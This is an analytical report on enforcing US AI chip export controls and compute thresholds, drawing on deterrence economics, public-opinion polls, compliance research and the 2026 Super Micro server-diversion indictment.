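# Enforcing AI chip export controls and compute limits when evasion pays and the public does not accept the rules

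## The rules, who enforces them, and when evasion pays

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips, mostly Nvidia graphics processors, which they install by the thousand in data centres. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most powerful of these chips out of China. Laws in Europe and some American states impose duties on developers whose AI models take more than a stated amount of computation to train, and some researchers want governments to set outright limits on computation. All of these rules cost somebody money. A Chinese buyer who cannot get a chip lawfully may pay well above the normal price, and the supplier keeps the difference.

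The main US enforcer is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It has about 300 enforcement positions for a trade worth well over $100 billion a year, so it relies heavily on sellers checking their own customers and on would-be smugglers expecting the penalty to outweigh the profit.

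### Why chips are easier to control than software

Data, algorithms and finished AI models are files, which copy too easily for a government to restrict. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware is the better target. A seller can refuse to hand over a physical object. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of electricity. Very few firms can make the chips. Nvidia and AMD design most of those on the open market, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print their finest circuits. One top-end chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so a large purchase leaves a trail of invoices and bank transfers.

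Computing power is also easy to count. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The TPPs of individual chips can be added to get the total for a server or data centre. Analysts also convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

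But the supply chain is concentrated only at the top. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some customers buy from Nvidia, others from server builders such as Super Micro or Dell, and others from resellers, which are small, numerous and spread around the world. A rule that is simple to impose on one company in California must still be enforced after the chips have changed owners several times in countries where the US government has no police. Sastry and colleagues count diversion and evasion among the weaknesses of their approach, along with better algorithms, which let a developer get the same result from fewer chips.

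### Licences, thresholds and caps

An export licence is government permission for a particular sale or transfer of a controlled item. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination and the parties. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom nobody may ship controlled US goods without a licence, which it usually refuses. The typical violation is diversion, in which someone declares a permitted buyer or destination, then moves the goods to a forbidden one and profits from the mark-up.

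A compute threshold applies instead to an activity, training a model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and a developer that exceeds the threshold takes on legal duties, such as testing the model or reporting on it. The EU's AI Act sets one such threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Developers may exceed the threshold if they fulfil these duties, so evasion spares them only the duties. A developer can evade the rules without smugglers by under-reporting its compute, because it usually has the only exact count.

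A compute cap is an absolute limit on computing power or training compute. Breaking a cap could be worth far more than evading a reporting requirement, because the violator would have a stronger model than every rival that complied. Caps on training remain proposals. The United States came closest to a cap on hardware with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have limited most countries to importing chips totaling about 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with exceptions for approved operators.

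That rule never took effect in practice, and the US has both tightened and loosened its controls since they began. BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In October 2023 it rewrote the technical limits after Nvidia designed chips for Chinese customers that fell just below them. The Trump administration restricted one of the successors to those chips, the H20, in April 2025, and in May it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, BIS stopped enforcing the rule but by mid-2026 had still not removed its text from the federal code. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for some advanced chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. A November 2026 rule addressed computing power that customers rent.

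### Who does what

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on licences, keeps the Entity List, inspects goods abroad and investigates violations. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, it processed about 30,500 licence applications in the calendar year, at an average of 62 days each. It made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment, and it detained 705 shipments and seized 232. BIS can impose civil fines on its own authority, and it can issue a denial order, which cuts a party off from US exports.

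These totals cover every controlled good, and many of the cases have nothing to do with computing. The year's convictions include some for sending guns to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and a jig grinder to Russia. The report does not count checks on AI chips separately.

The Justice Department, not BIS, brings the criminal cases that can send violators to prison. Agents from BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations often build these cases together, as they did in the chip case described in the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. One defendant in that case faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that authorizes the controls. Another faces up to 10 years for conspiring to smuggle goods out of the country.

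Customs and Border Protection officers can inspect, hold or seize outgoing cargo at the ports. Exporters must file the details of controlled shipments electronically before the cargo leaves, and Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and customs can read the filings. But exporters supply the information themselves, so someone who intends to divert a shipment will lie about what is in it or who will receive it.

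Sellers do most of the daily checking. An exporter has to work out whether its product needs a licence and run a know-your-customer check, which covers who the buyer is, who owns it, and what it will do with the goods. If the exporter sees a suspicious sign, which BIS calls a red flag, it must ask further, and it may not deliberately stay ignorant. Once a reseller has the chips, however, Nvidia or the server builder is liable for what happens to them only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Foreign resellers remain liable under US law. BIS can fine them without anyone's consent, but the Justice Department needs an extradition to try them, and investigators may need a foreign government's help even to see their books.

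The large corporate cases of the past two years look unlike smuggling. BIS alleged that Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, had "reason to know" that one customer was an alias for a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Cadence pleaded guilty and faced $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, moved some assembly to South Korea and shipped from there to a listed customer. BIS found that the company's compliance staff had applied a legal test that does not appear in the export rules. Miller & Chevalier also describe a $36 million penalty on the German firm Bosch, whose US export compliance team was too small to deal with a rule BIS added in 2020.

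### The budget, and what Congress granted

*FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave to a House committee in July, puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. CyberScoop's opinion article *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026) gives the same figure for 2025, but that year is probably wrong. The bureau's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows only $86 million for enforcement in fiscal 2024. Fiscal 2025 was probably close to that, because the bureau's total budget stood at $191 million until Congress raised it for 2026.

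| Fiscal year | BIS total | Enforcement | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | $191 million | $86 million | 247 |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | $192 million | 473 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | $122 million | 299 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million | 669 |

The enacted total for 2026 comes from a summary by the House Appropriations Committee. Congress gave BIS $44 million of the extra $112 million that the administration had wanted. For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would provide the full $450 million requested, while a November draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would provide about $414 million. Neither figure had become law by early December 2026. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that a stopgap law was keeping the government at largely 2026 levels until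 11 December and that the Senate had passed none of the year's spending bills. The White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap to the end of March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but the chip trade has grown much faster. Nvidia alone reported about $115 billion of data-centre revenue for the year to January 2025. BIS's entire enforcement budget, which covers all goods, was less than 0.1% of that. A single indictment of March 2026 alleges the diversion of $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers, about twenty times BIS's enforcement budget for this year. According to BIS's budget submission, each agent has 26 open cases and another 19 leads.

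Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has told Congress that fines would cover the cost of more agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The record partly supports him, since civil and criminal penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But this income is uneven, and Cadence alone accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed in 2025. Fines are also an odd measure of an agency meant to prevent violations, because an agency that deterred all of them would collect nothing.

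### Becker's model

Kessler complained in the same testimony that too many businesses used to see export controls as "a cost of doing business". The economist Gary Becker had modeled that attitude mathematically in his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*. The offender in his model is an ordinary, rational person who compares the gamble of breaking the law with the honest alternative and chooses whichever is worth more to him.

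Let Y be the offender's income if he gets away with it, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability that he suffers it, and U the value he puts on a given income. His expected utility from the offence is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For someone who cares only about the average outcome in dollars and would otherwise earn nothing from the deal, evasion pays when the gain exceeds p × f. Deterrence, in this sense, means making p × f at least as large as the gain.

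A risk-neutral person is indifferent between a small chance of a large fine and a large chance of a small one, provided that the probability times the fine is the same. Inspectors cost the government money and a higher fine costs it very little, so Becker's reasoning favours heavy fines with modest policing. Export control can follow that advice only so far, because the 2018 statute caps a civil fine at twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. BIS sometimes goes to that limit. Fortune (2026) reports that Applied Materials shipped $126 million of equipment, and the company agreed to pay $252 million.

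Suppose a trader buys servers for $100 million and resells them in China at 1.5 times cost, earning $50 million. The maximum fine, taking the purchase as the transaction, is $200 million. If he has a 25% chance of having to pay it, the fine costs him $50 million on average and he breaks even. If the servers sell for twice their cost, he earns $100 million and comes out $50 million ahead on average. BIS would then have to catch and fine half of all such traders to remove the average profit. The break-even probability is the gain divided by the fine, so it reaches 100% at three times cost. Above that price, even a trader who was sure to be fined would make a profit.

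Forfeiture changes these numbers a good deal. A court can order a convicted offender to give up the proceeds of the crime, and a trader who forfeits the whole sale price loses what he paid for the servers. The table adds that loss to the fine.

| Resale price | Gain | Average profit at 25%, fine only | Break-even probability, fine only | Average profit at 25%, fine and forfeiture | Break-even probability, fine and forfeiture |
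|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × cost | $50m | $0 | 25% | −$37.5m | 14% |
| 2 × cost | $100m | $50m | 50% | $0 | 25% |
| 3 × cost | $200m | $150m | 100% | $75m | 40% |

The maximum fine also depends on which transaction BIS bases it on. If BIS used the resale at double the price, the maximum would be $400 million, and a 25% chance of paying it would again wipe out the profit.

The 25% is a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, not an estimate of how often smugglers get caught. The probability p is the chance that investigators find the shipment, prove who was responsible and collect the fine. If they detect one deal in four but collect in only half of those, p falls to 12.5% and a trader who resells at 1.5 times cost makes $25 million on average. Delay also helps the trader, because a later fine is worth less today. Bosch paid in June 2026 over a rule that dates from 2020. At a discount rate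 of 10% a year, a $200 million fine six years from now is worth about $113 million today, which raises the break-even probability at 1.5 times cost from 25% to 44%.

Collection is the worst problem, I think it is fair to say, for any penalty in money.

A shell company with $5 million can lose no more than that, even if the statute allows a larger penalty. Forfeiture also fails if the proceeds are held where US courts cannot reach them. Seizing the servers at the port avoids these problems, because the trader loses $100 million of goods before selling any.

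Prison can punish people who have no money to pay a fine. It also falls on individuals, while the profit usually goes to a firm. An employee who earns a $1 million commission on the deal and runs a 25% risk of prison should refuse if he would pay more than $4 million to avoid prison. Actual sentences fall well short of the 20-year maximum. The 65 people and companies convicted in BIS cases in fiscal 2025 received a total of 2,668 months, an average of about three and a half years. These figures include gun and drug cases.

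The threat of losing supply deters established firms. Suppose a reseller makes $40 million a year from lawful sales of Nvidia servers and would lose five years of that business if it received a denial order or Nvidia stopped selling to it. That loss adds $200 million to its punishment, and at a 25% risk the deal at double price no longer pays. A front company set up last month for one transaction has no lawful business to lose, so the same law can deter a firm like Applied Materials but have little effect on a smuggler.

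Becker's model also fits the smuggler better because he knows that he is breaking the law. According to BIS, Applied Materials and Bosch had staff who misread the rules or lacked the expertise to apply them, and a firm cannot weigh the penalty for a violation it has not noticed. Heavier fines may still persuade such firms to hire better compliance staff. Kessler says that stronger enforcement has already changed how businesses behave, but his evidence is the rise in penalties, which more violations could also have caused.

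### Legitimacy

The model also leaves out people who obey a rule because they think they should. Legitimacy is the belief, among people affected by a rule, that its maker has the right to impose it and that they ought to obey it. People can dislike a rule and still regard it as legitimate, as many taxpayers do. They can also think a rule is sensible but deny that a foreign government has the right to impose it on them.

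Becker's test can account for whether a person accepts the rule by adding a term, M, for the discomfort or loss of standing he would suffer from breaking a rule he accepts. Evasion pays only when the gain exceeds p × f + M. For someone who rejects the rule, M is zero, or negative if his colleagues admire him for defying it. Rejection may also lower p, because investigators depend on tips from employees, records from banks and help from foreign officials, and people who think a rule is unjust have less reason to provide these. The size of these effects in practice is an empirical question.

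Acceptance can vary widely between groups. Voters seldom handle AI chips, but they elect the legislators who fund BIS. Regulated firms may accept the law but dispute the need for more of it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for example, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". CyberScoop's article contrasts his remark with the later indictments. Model developers would bear most of the burden of thresholds and caps, and their engineers are best placed to report a hidden training run.

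A reseller in a transit country may break American law without breaking any local one, and his government may value the data-centre business more than Washington's approval. China has no reason to help enforce rules aimed at it, and it can bargain over them. In late 2025 BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule until November 2026 in response to trade negotiations with Beijing. The rule had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed parties. But China's government has also pressed Chinese firms to buy domestic chips, which reduces demand for smuggled ones.

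Even the agency that issues a rule can later reject it. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of one administration, and in its annual report under the next, it called the rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have alienated American partners. A firm that prepared to comply in the meantime might have done better to wait.

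## What surveys and experiments show about acceptance, audits and penalties

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI and to keep advanced chips from China, at least when a pollster describes the rule to them. Opposition comes from part of the chip industry, buyers abroad and the Chinese public. The best evidence on whether such opposition makes a rule unenforceable comes from studies of tax offices, factory inspections and music piracy.

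### Whether the public rejects the rules

American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that campaigns for a ban on AI chip sales to China, had YouGov survey 1,000 Americans in early May. Respondents read an argument for selling chips (American companies would come to lead the Chinese market) and one against (the United States should keep the largest lead it can), then chose a side. They next read about a compromise, selling chips a year or two behind the best, and could switch to it. In the end, 58% wanted no sales, 33% would sell only the older chips and 9% would sell the most advanced.

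The compromise is roughly current US policy. The Trump administration has approved sales of the H200, which The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) describes as one of Nvidia's more powerful chips but not its most advanced. Most respondents would therefore go further than their government. However, the pollsters told them that the United States was "far ahead of China" in AI chips, which may have made them more inclined to protect that lead. Support for a full ban was lower among the youngest adults, at 39%, though only 122 of them took part.

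The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter rules, surveyed 1,023 likely voters on 18 June for its *Export Control Toplines* (2026). The pollsters told them that the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chip exporters "to add checks and report signs that chips are being sent to banned countries". Sixty percent supported the bill, 15% opposed it and 24% were not sure. The pollsters did not mention the cost of the checks or the industry's objections, so the 60% reflects support for the bill's aim more than for the bill itself.

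Questions about AI regulation in general produce larger majorities. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey that made respondents choose between safety rules and speed. Fox News posed a similar choice in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (December 2025) and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) also varied the alternative it offered respondents.

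| Poll | Sample | Preferred option | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, 80% | Develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules, 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, about 20% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public interest, 80% | Promote innovation, 19% |
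| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% |
| Same poll | Same | Mandatory safety standards, 66% | Ban on AI more powerful than today's, 21% |
| Same poll | Same | Ban on AI more powerful than today's, 63% | No regulation, 17% |

The last two rows show why a single number can mislead. Support for a temporary ban, which would last until research proved stronger systems safe, tripled when the pollsters removed mandatory standards from the options. Many people who chose the ban seem to have been rejecting the option of no regulation.

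Polls on stopping or slowing AI development vary in the same way. In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. The institute campaigns for a pause. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, very few wanted AI stopped completely, and the common answer was to slow it down.

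Few polls have asked about compute caps. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) comes closest, asking respondents how much they agreed with "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train AI smarter than humans. The researchers averaged the answers with those on bans on smarter-than-human AI and sentient machines, so their measure cannot isolate support for the cap. Other polls show that many Americans dislike data centres in general. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll in which about two-thirds opposed building new ones. A cap might gain support from people whose concern is a data centre near their home.

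### What people will pay for

Support for restricting trade with China falls when the restriction might raise prices. Alabama Public Radio's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) reports a poll by NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos in which seven in ten respondents would ban US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. But 62% opposed a significant cut in trade with China, especially because it could raise prices. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* puts support for broad trade cuts at 34%, down from 57% in 2021. Even among American Compass's respondents, 66% wanted President Trump to seek a deal with more economic cooperation, and only 12% wanted him to take a hard line.

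A chip ban is easy to support because few households buy AI servers and the lost sales fall on Nvidia. The drawbacks described in polls on AI regulation are just as remote. Gallup's respondents accepted that AI might develop "more slowly", and in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the lead in AI passed to China. The pollsters did not ask either group to accept a higher electricity bill or a tax to pay for export agents. Despite public approval, Congress gave BIS less than half of the funding increase requested for 2026.

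The argument politicians use most against limits is that the United States would lose to China, and surveys differ on how much the public cares about American leadership in AI. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But only 43% told Pew Research Center (2026) that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. I think the difference is mostly due to wording, since "important" is a weaker claim than "extremely or very important".

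Approving of a rule is also different from believing it is legitimate. In a 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. About four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). When Fox asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% the states and 24% Congress. These answers mostly express doubt about competence, and none of the pollsters asked whether people felt obliged to obey the rules.

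In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. They randomly and independently varied each regulation's aim, who would run it and whether it was national or international, so they could estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, though the difference was not statistically significant in China. Chinese respondents were still among the strongest supporters of regulating AI, and they preferred national to international rules. Americans had no clear preference between the two.

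The Chinese public is hardly hostile to AI rules in general, but it does object to American ones aimed at China. China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports a survey in which respondents backed retaliation against new US export sanctions even if it harmed China's economy. They most favoured restricting exports of rare earths, metals required for many electronic goods.

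In the United States, objections come mainly from firms that lose sales. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who accepts some limits on national security grounds, told Congress in December 2026 that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry. The Korea Times notes that Nvidia has a financial interest in a Chinese market Huang has valued at $50 billion, and that Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, takes the opposite view of how sales would affect Chinese chipmakers. This dispute is about whether the rule works, and a firm that loses the argument can still comply.

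### Tyler's case for legitimacy

*Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, makes the best-known case that acceptance affects behaviour. Tyler's interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and reached 804 of them again a year later. They asked respondents how often they broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. They also asked how likely the police were to catch an offender, whether the acts were wrong, how strongly respondents felt obliged to obey the law, and how strongly they supported the police and courts.

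People who felt more obliged to obey and had more respect for the authorities reported fewer offences, even after Tyler adjusted for the other answers. Fear of getting caught explained less than these attitudes did, and personal morality explained more. This is a problem for a chip regulator, because few people have a moral intuition about a chip's total processing performance. Tyler also found that respondents who had dealt with the police or a court judged them largely by whether the procedure had been fair, and less by whether they had won.

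A survey of this kind cannot show that legitimacy caused the obedience. Someone whose parents taught him to respect authority may both trust the police and drive slowly. Someone who shoplifts may come to despise the police to excuse himself, so the behaviour shapes the belief. Interviewing people twice helps establish which came first, but it does not rule out a common cause. Tyler also relied only on people's own reports of what they did. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made these objections in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), a review that found little evidence that changing how officials treat people changes whether they obey.

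Later experiments partly support Tyler's argument. Weisburd and colleagues (2022) gave some police officers in three American cities intensive training in fair treatment. Crime fell by 14% more in the places those officers patrolled than in places patrolled by officers with ordinary training. But residents there did not rate the police as more legitimate, so it is hard to attribute the fall to the belief in police legitimacy that Tyler emphasises.

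A German church tax gives a cleaner measure of how many people obey a rule without fear of punishment. Church members in Bavaria owed a small local tax that nobody enforced. Dwenger, Kleven, Rasul and Rincke (2016) compared what members paid with what they owed and found that about one in five paid in full or more, while the rest underpaid. When the church threatened audits, payments rose, and there was no sign that the threat discouraged those who already paid from duty. In Becker's model, M is the loss a person feels from breaking a rule he accepts. Here it was large enough for about a fifth of members to give up a small saving.

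### Persons and firms

The people who run a company may feel a sense of duty, even though the company itself cannot. Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson (1996) gave business students and executives written scenarios about corporate crimes such as price-fixing and asked how likely they would be to take part. The risk of punishment made almost no difference to those who thought the act seriously wrong, but it mattered to those with weaker objections. Respondents were only stating intentions and faced no consequences for their answers, but the results suggest why the same penalty may be unnecessary for some managers and necessary for others.

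Søren Winter and Peter May (2001) studied something closer to real business conduct when they surveyed Danish farmers subject to environmental rules. A sense of duty and the opinions of others predicted compliance about as well as the calculation of costs and penalties did. Knowing the rules also mattered, which fits the errors at Applied Materials and Bosch better than any theory of motive. However, a farmer owns the business, while in a large firm the manager who feels a duty to comply may not be the one who approves the sale.

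Buyers can also seek out resellers who are willing to break the law. If ten resellers refuse to divert servers because they accept the law, the eleventh gets the order at a higher price. Speed limits work fairly well if nine in ten drivers obey them, but a few willing intermediaries can move a great many chips. Employees who accept the law may still report violations, even when the firm's owner feels no duty to obey it.

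### A rejected law in Sweden

On 1 April 2009 Sweden introduced a law that let copyright holders ask a court to order an internet provider to name the customer behind an internet address. Until then, people who shared music illegally had been nearly anonymous. Each person gained little, just free songs and films, but many Swedes did it and saw nothing wrong with it. The Pirate Party, which campaigned for legal file sharing, won 7% of the Swedish vote in the European election that June.

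In *Piracy and Music Sales* (2014), Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such reform at the time, to separate the reform's effect from regional trends. Over the first six months, internet traffic in Sweden was about 16% lower than the comparison predicted and music sales were 36% higher. After that, the effects almost disappeared. A Stockholm court convicted the men behind The Pirate Bay, a large file-sharing site, in the same April, and the publicity may account for some of the initial drop in traffic.

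Rights holders could easily detect violations by recording the IP addresses of people sharing a file, but it was hard to identify the people behind those addresses. Some Swedish internet providers objected to the law and began deleting the records that would have linked addresses to customers. An early case brought by audiobook publishers against the provider ePhone took three years to get a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice. People who had stopped sharing files in April for fear of a damages claim could see by autumn that hardly anyone had received one.

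Adermon and Liang attribute the fading to weak enforcement. Rejection of the law may have caused that weakness, since the providers controlled the evidence and had customers who wanted it deleted. Måns Svensson and Stefan Larsson (2012) surveyed young Swedes before and after the reform and found that fewer shared files afterwards, though their view of whether sharing was acceptable had barely changed. The law changed behaviour for as long as people expected it to be enforced. A data-centre operator could protect its tenants in much the same way by keeping no record of them.

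### Who reports and who pays the auditor

Denmark collects high taxes with little evasion, and one explanation is that Danes consider their taxes legitimate. Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner, Pedersen and Saez tested an alternative in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). The Danish tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers in both groups, warning of a possible or certain audit.

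Danish auditors found that evasion was well under 1% on income that an employer or bank had already reported to the tax authority, and around 40% on income that only the taxpayer reported. Total evasion was low because employers and banks report nearly all Danish income. Earlier audits and warning letters made people declare more of their self-reported income but had no effect on the rest, because there was almost no evasion there to correct.

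This pattern is hard to explain by a general respect for the tax system. People with self-reported income are often self-employed and could differ from others in honesty, but the researchers found that the type of income predicted evasion far better than a person's social characteristics. When an employer has reported a wage, the probability of detection, p, is close to one, far above the audit rate of a few percent, because a computer can compare the employer's figure with the taxpayer's.

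The method fails if the two parties agree to lie. An employer who pays in cash and a worker who takes it both save tax, and the auditors probably missed some of those deals. A chip seller's report on its customer is useful for the same reason as the bank's, provided that the seller gains nothing by lying. Nvidia's records of shipments to a server builder could expose a discrepancy, but a reseller who shares in the mark-up will falsely name an acceptable end user on the form.

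Something close to that conflict existed in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The factory chose the auditor and paid him, often less than a proper audit would cost. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, which they reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). At about half the plants they changed the auditor's position in several ways:

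- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid him a fixed fee.
- Engineers revisited some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and the plants they audited cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

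Plants that evaded the rule saved the cost of running pollution equipment. The regulator could already close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and both groups faced these same penalties. Owners also had no new reason to accept the rule, but they polluted less once the regulator was likely to receive accurate pollution figures. The experiment doesn't show which change had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A chip exporter that picks and pays its own auditor would put that auditor under the same pressure that corrupted the old system.

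Extra visits by the government's own inspectors achieved less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, reports an experiment on 960 Gujarat plants in which the regulator doubled inspections at a random half and chose the extra visits by lot. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, and random visits found few of them. The researchers estimated from a model fitted to the results that inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

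Random inspection also lets a regulator estimate how much evasion there is. The Danish audits could measure evasion only because the authority had not picked the suspicious returns. A regulator that only follows tips learns a lot about the people it suspects but cannot tell how many others are evading. To estimate how many chips are diverted, BIS would have to inspect some cases at random and miss some violations it would likely have caught by following tips.

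### Certainty, severity and corporate penalties

In the simplest version of Becker's model, a government can deter equally well by catching more offenders or by punishing them harder. Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much better evidence for catching more offenders. Visible policing in the right places reduces crime fairly consistently, while lengthening already long prison sentences has little measurable effect.

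One of the studies behind that conclusion, by David Lee and Justin McCrary, followed young offenders in Florida past their eighteenth birthday, when they became liable to adult punishment. Their offending fell by about 2% that week, though it should have dropped sharply if severity deterred them. They may not have known how much the penalties had risen, or may have cared little about prison years far in the future. Both explanations could also apply to resellers who face a maximum of 20 years, since few of them have read the statute.

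Nagin notes that the evidence on "certainty" concerns the chance of apprehension, which may not lead to prosecution, conviction or a sentence. He also distinguishes between police arresting people after a crime and discouraging crime by being visibly present. Nearly all of BIS's end-use checks happen after shipment, so they are more like arrests than a visible police presence.

Most of this research concerns street crime, and a server broker who consults a lawyer should know more about penalties than a teenage offender does. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied established companies that ran American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a state fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Much of the fall came at mills that had not been fined, whose managers had evidently changed their view of the regulator. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine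 had no detectable effect.

The wider evidence on companies is weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed about a hundred studies of laws, inspections and punishments. It found only a modest effect from law and no consistent effect from punitive sanctions alone. Programmes that combined several measures, such as regular inspection and help understanding the rules, did better. The review cautions that many of the studies were poor and that their methods differed too much for firm comparison.

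The mills help explain why the two findings can both be right. A paper mill stays in one place and discharges into the same river, and its manager expects the same inspector next year, so the manager has good reason to notice when a neighbouring mill pays a fine. Firms learn little from a one-time punishment of a firm that expects no further inspections.

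## Smuggled Nvidia servers, 2023 to 2026

The largest AI chip case so far began inside an established firm. Such firms should be easier to deter than front companies, because they have a lawful business to lose. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

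### The buyer in Southeast Asia

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the servers went through a Southeast Asian firm that prosecutors call Company-1. Prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the co-founder, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the manager, told Company-1's executives what to order. They describe Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, the broker, as a "fixer". Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1, which claimed to be the end user. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

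Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of them went to China, including at least $510 million worth in about three weeks from late April to mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a firm figure. The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the start of the conspiracy to around October 2023, the month BIS rewrote its technical limits on chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, Company-1 was in Thailand and the servers ended up with the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

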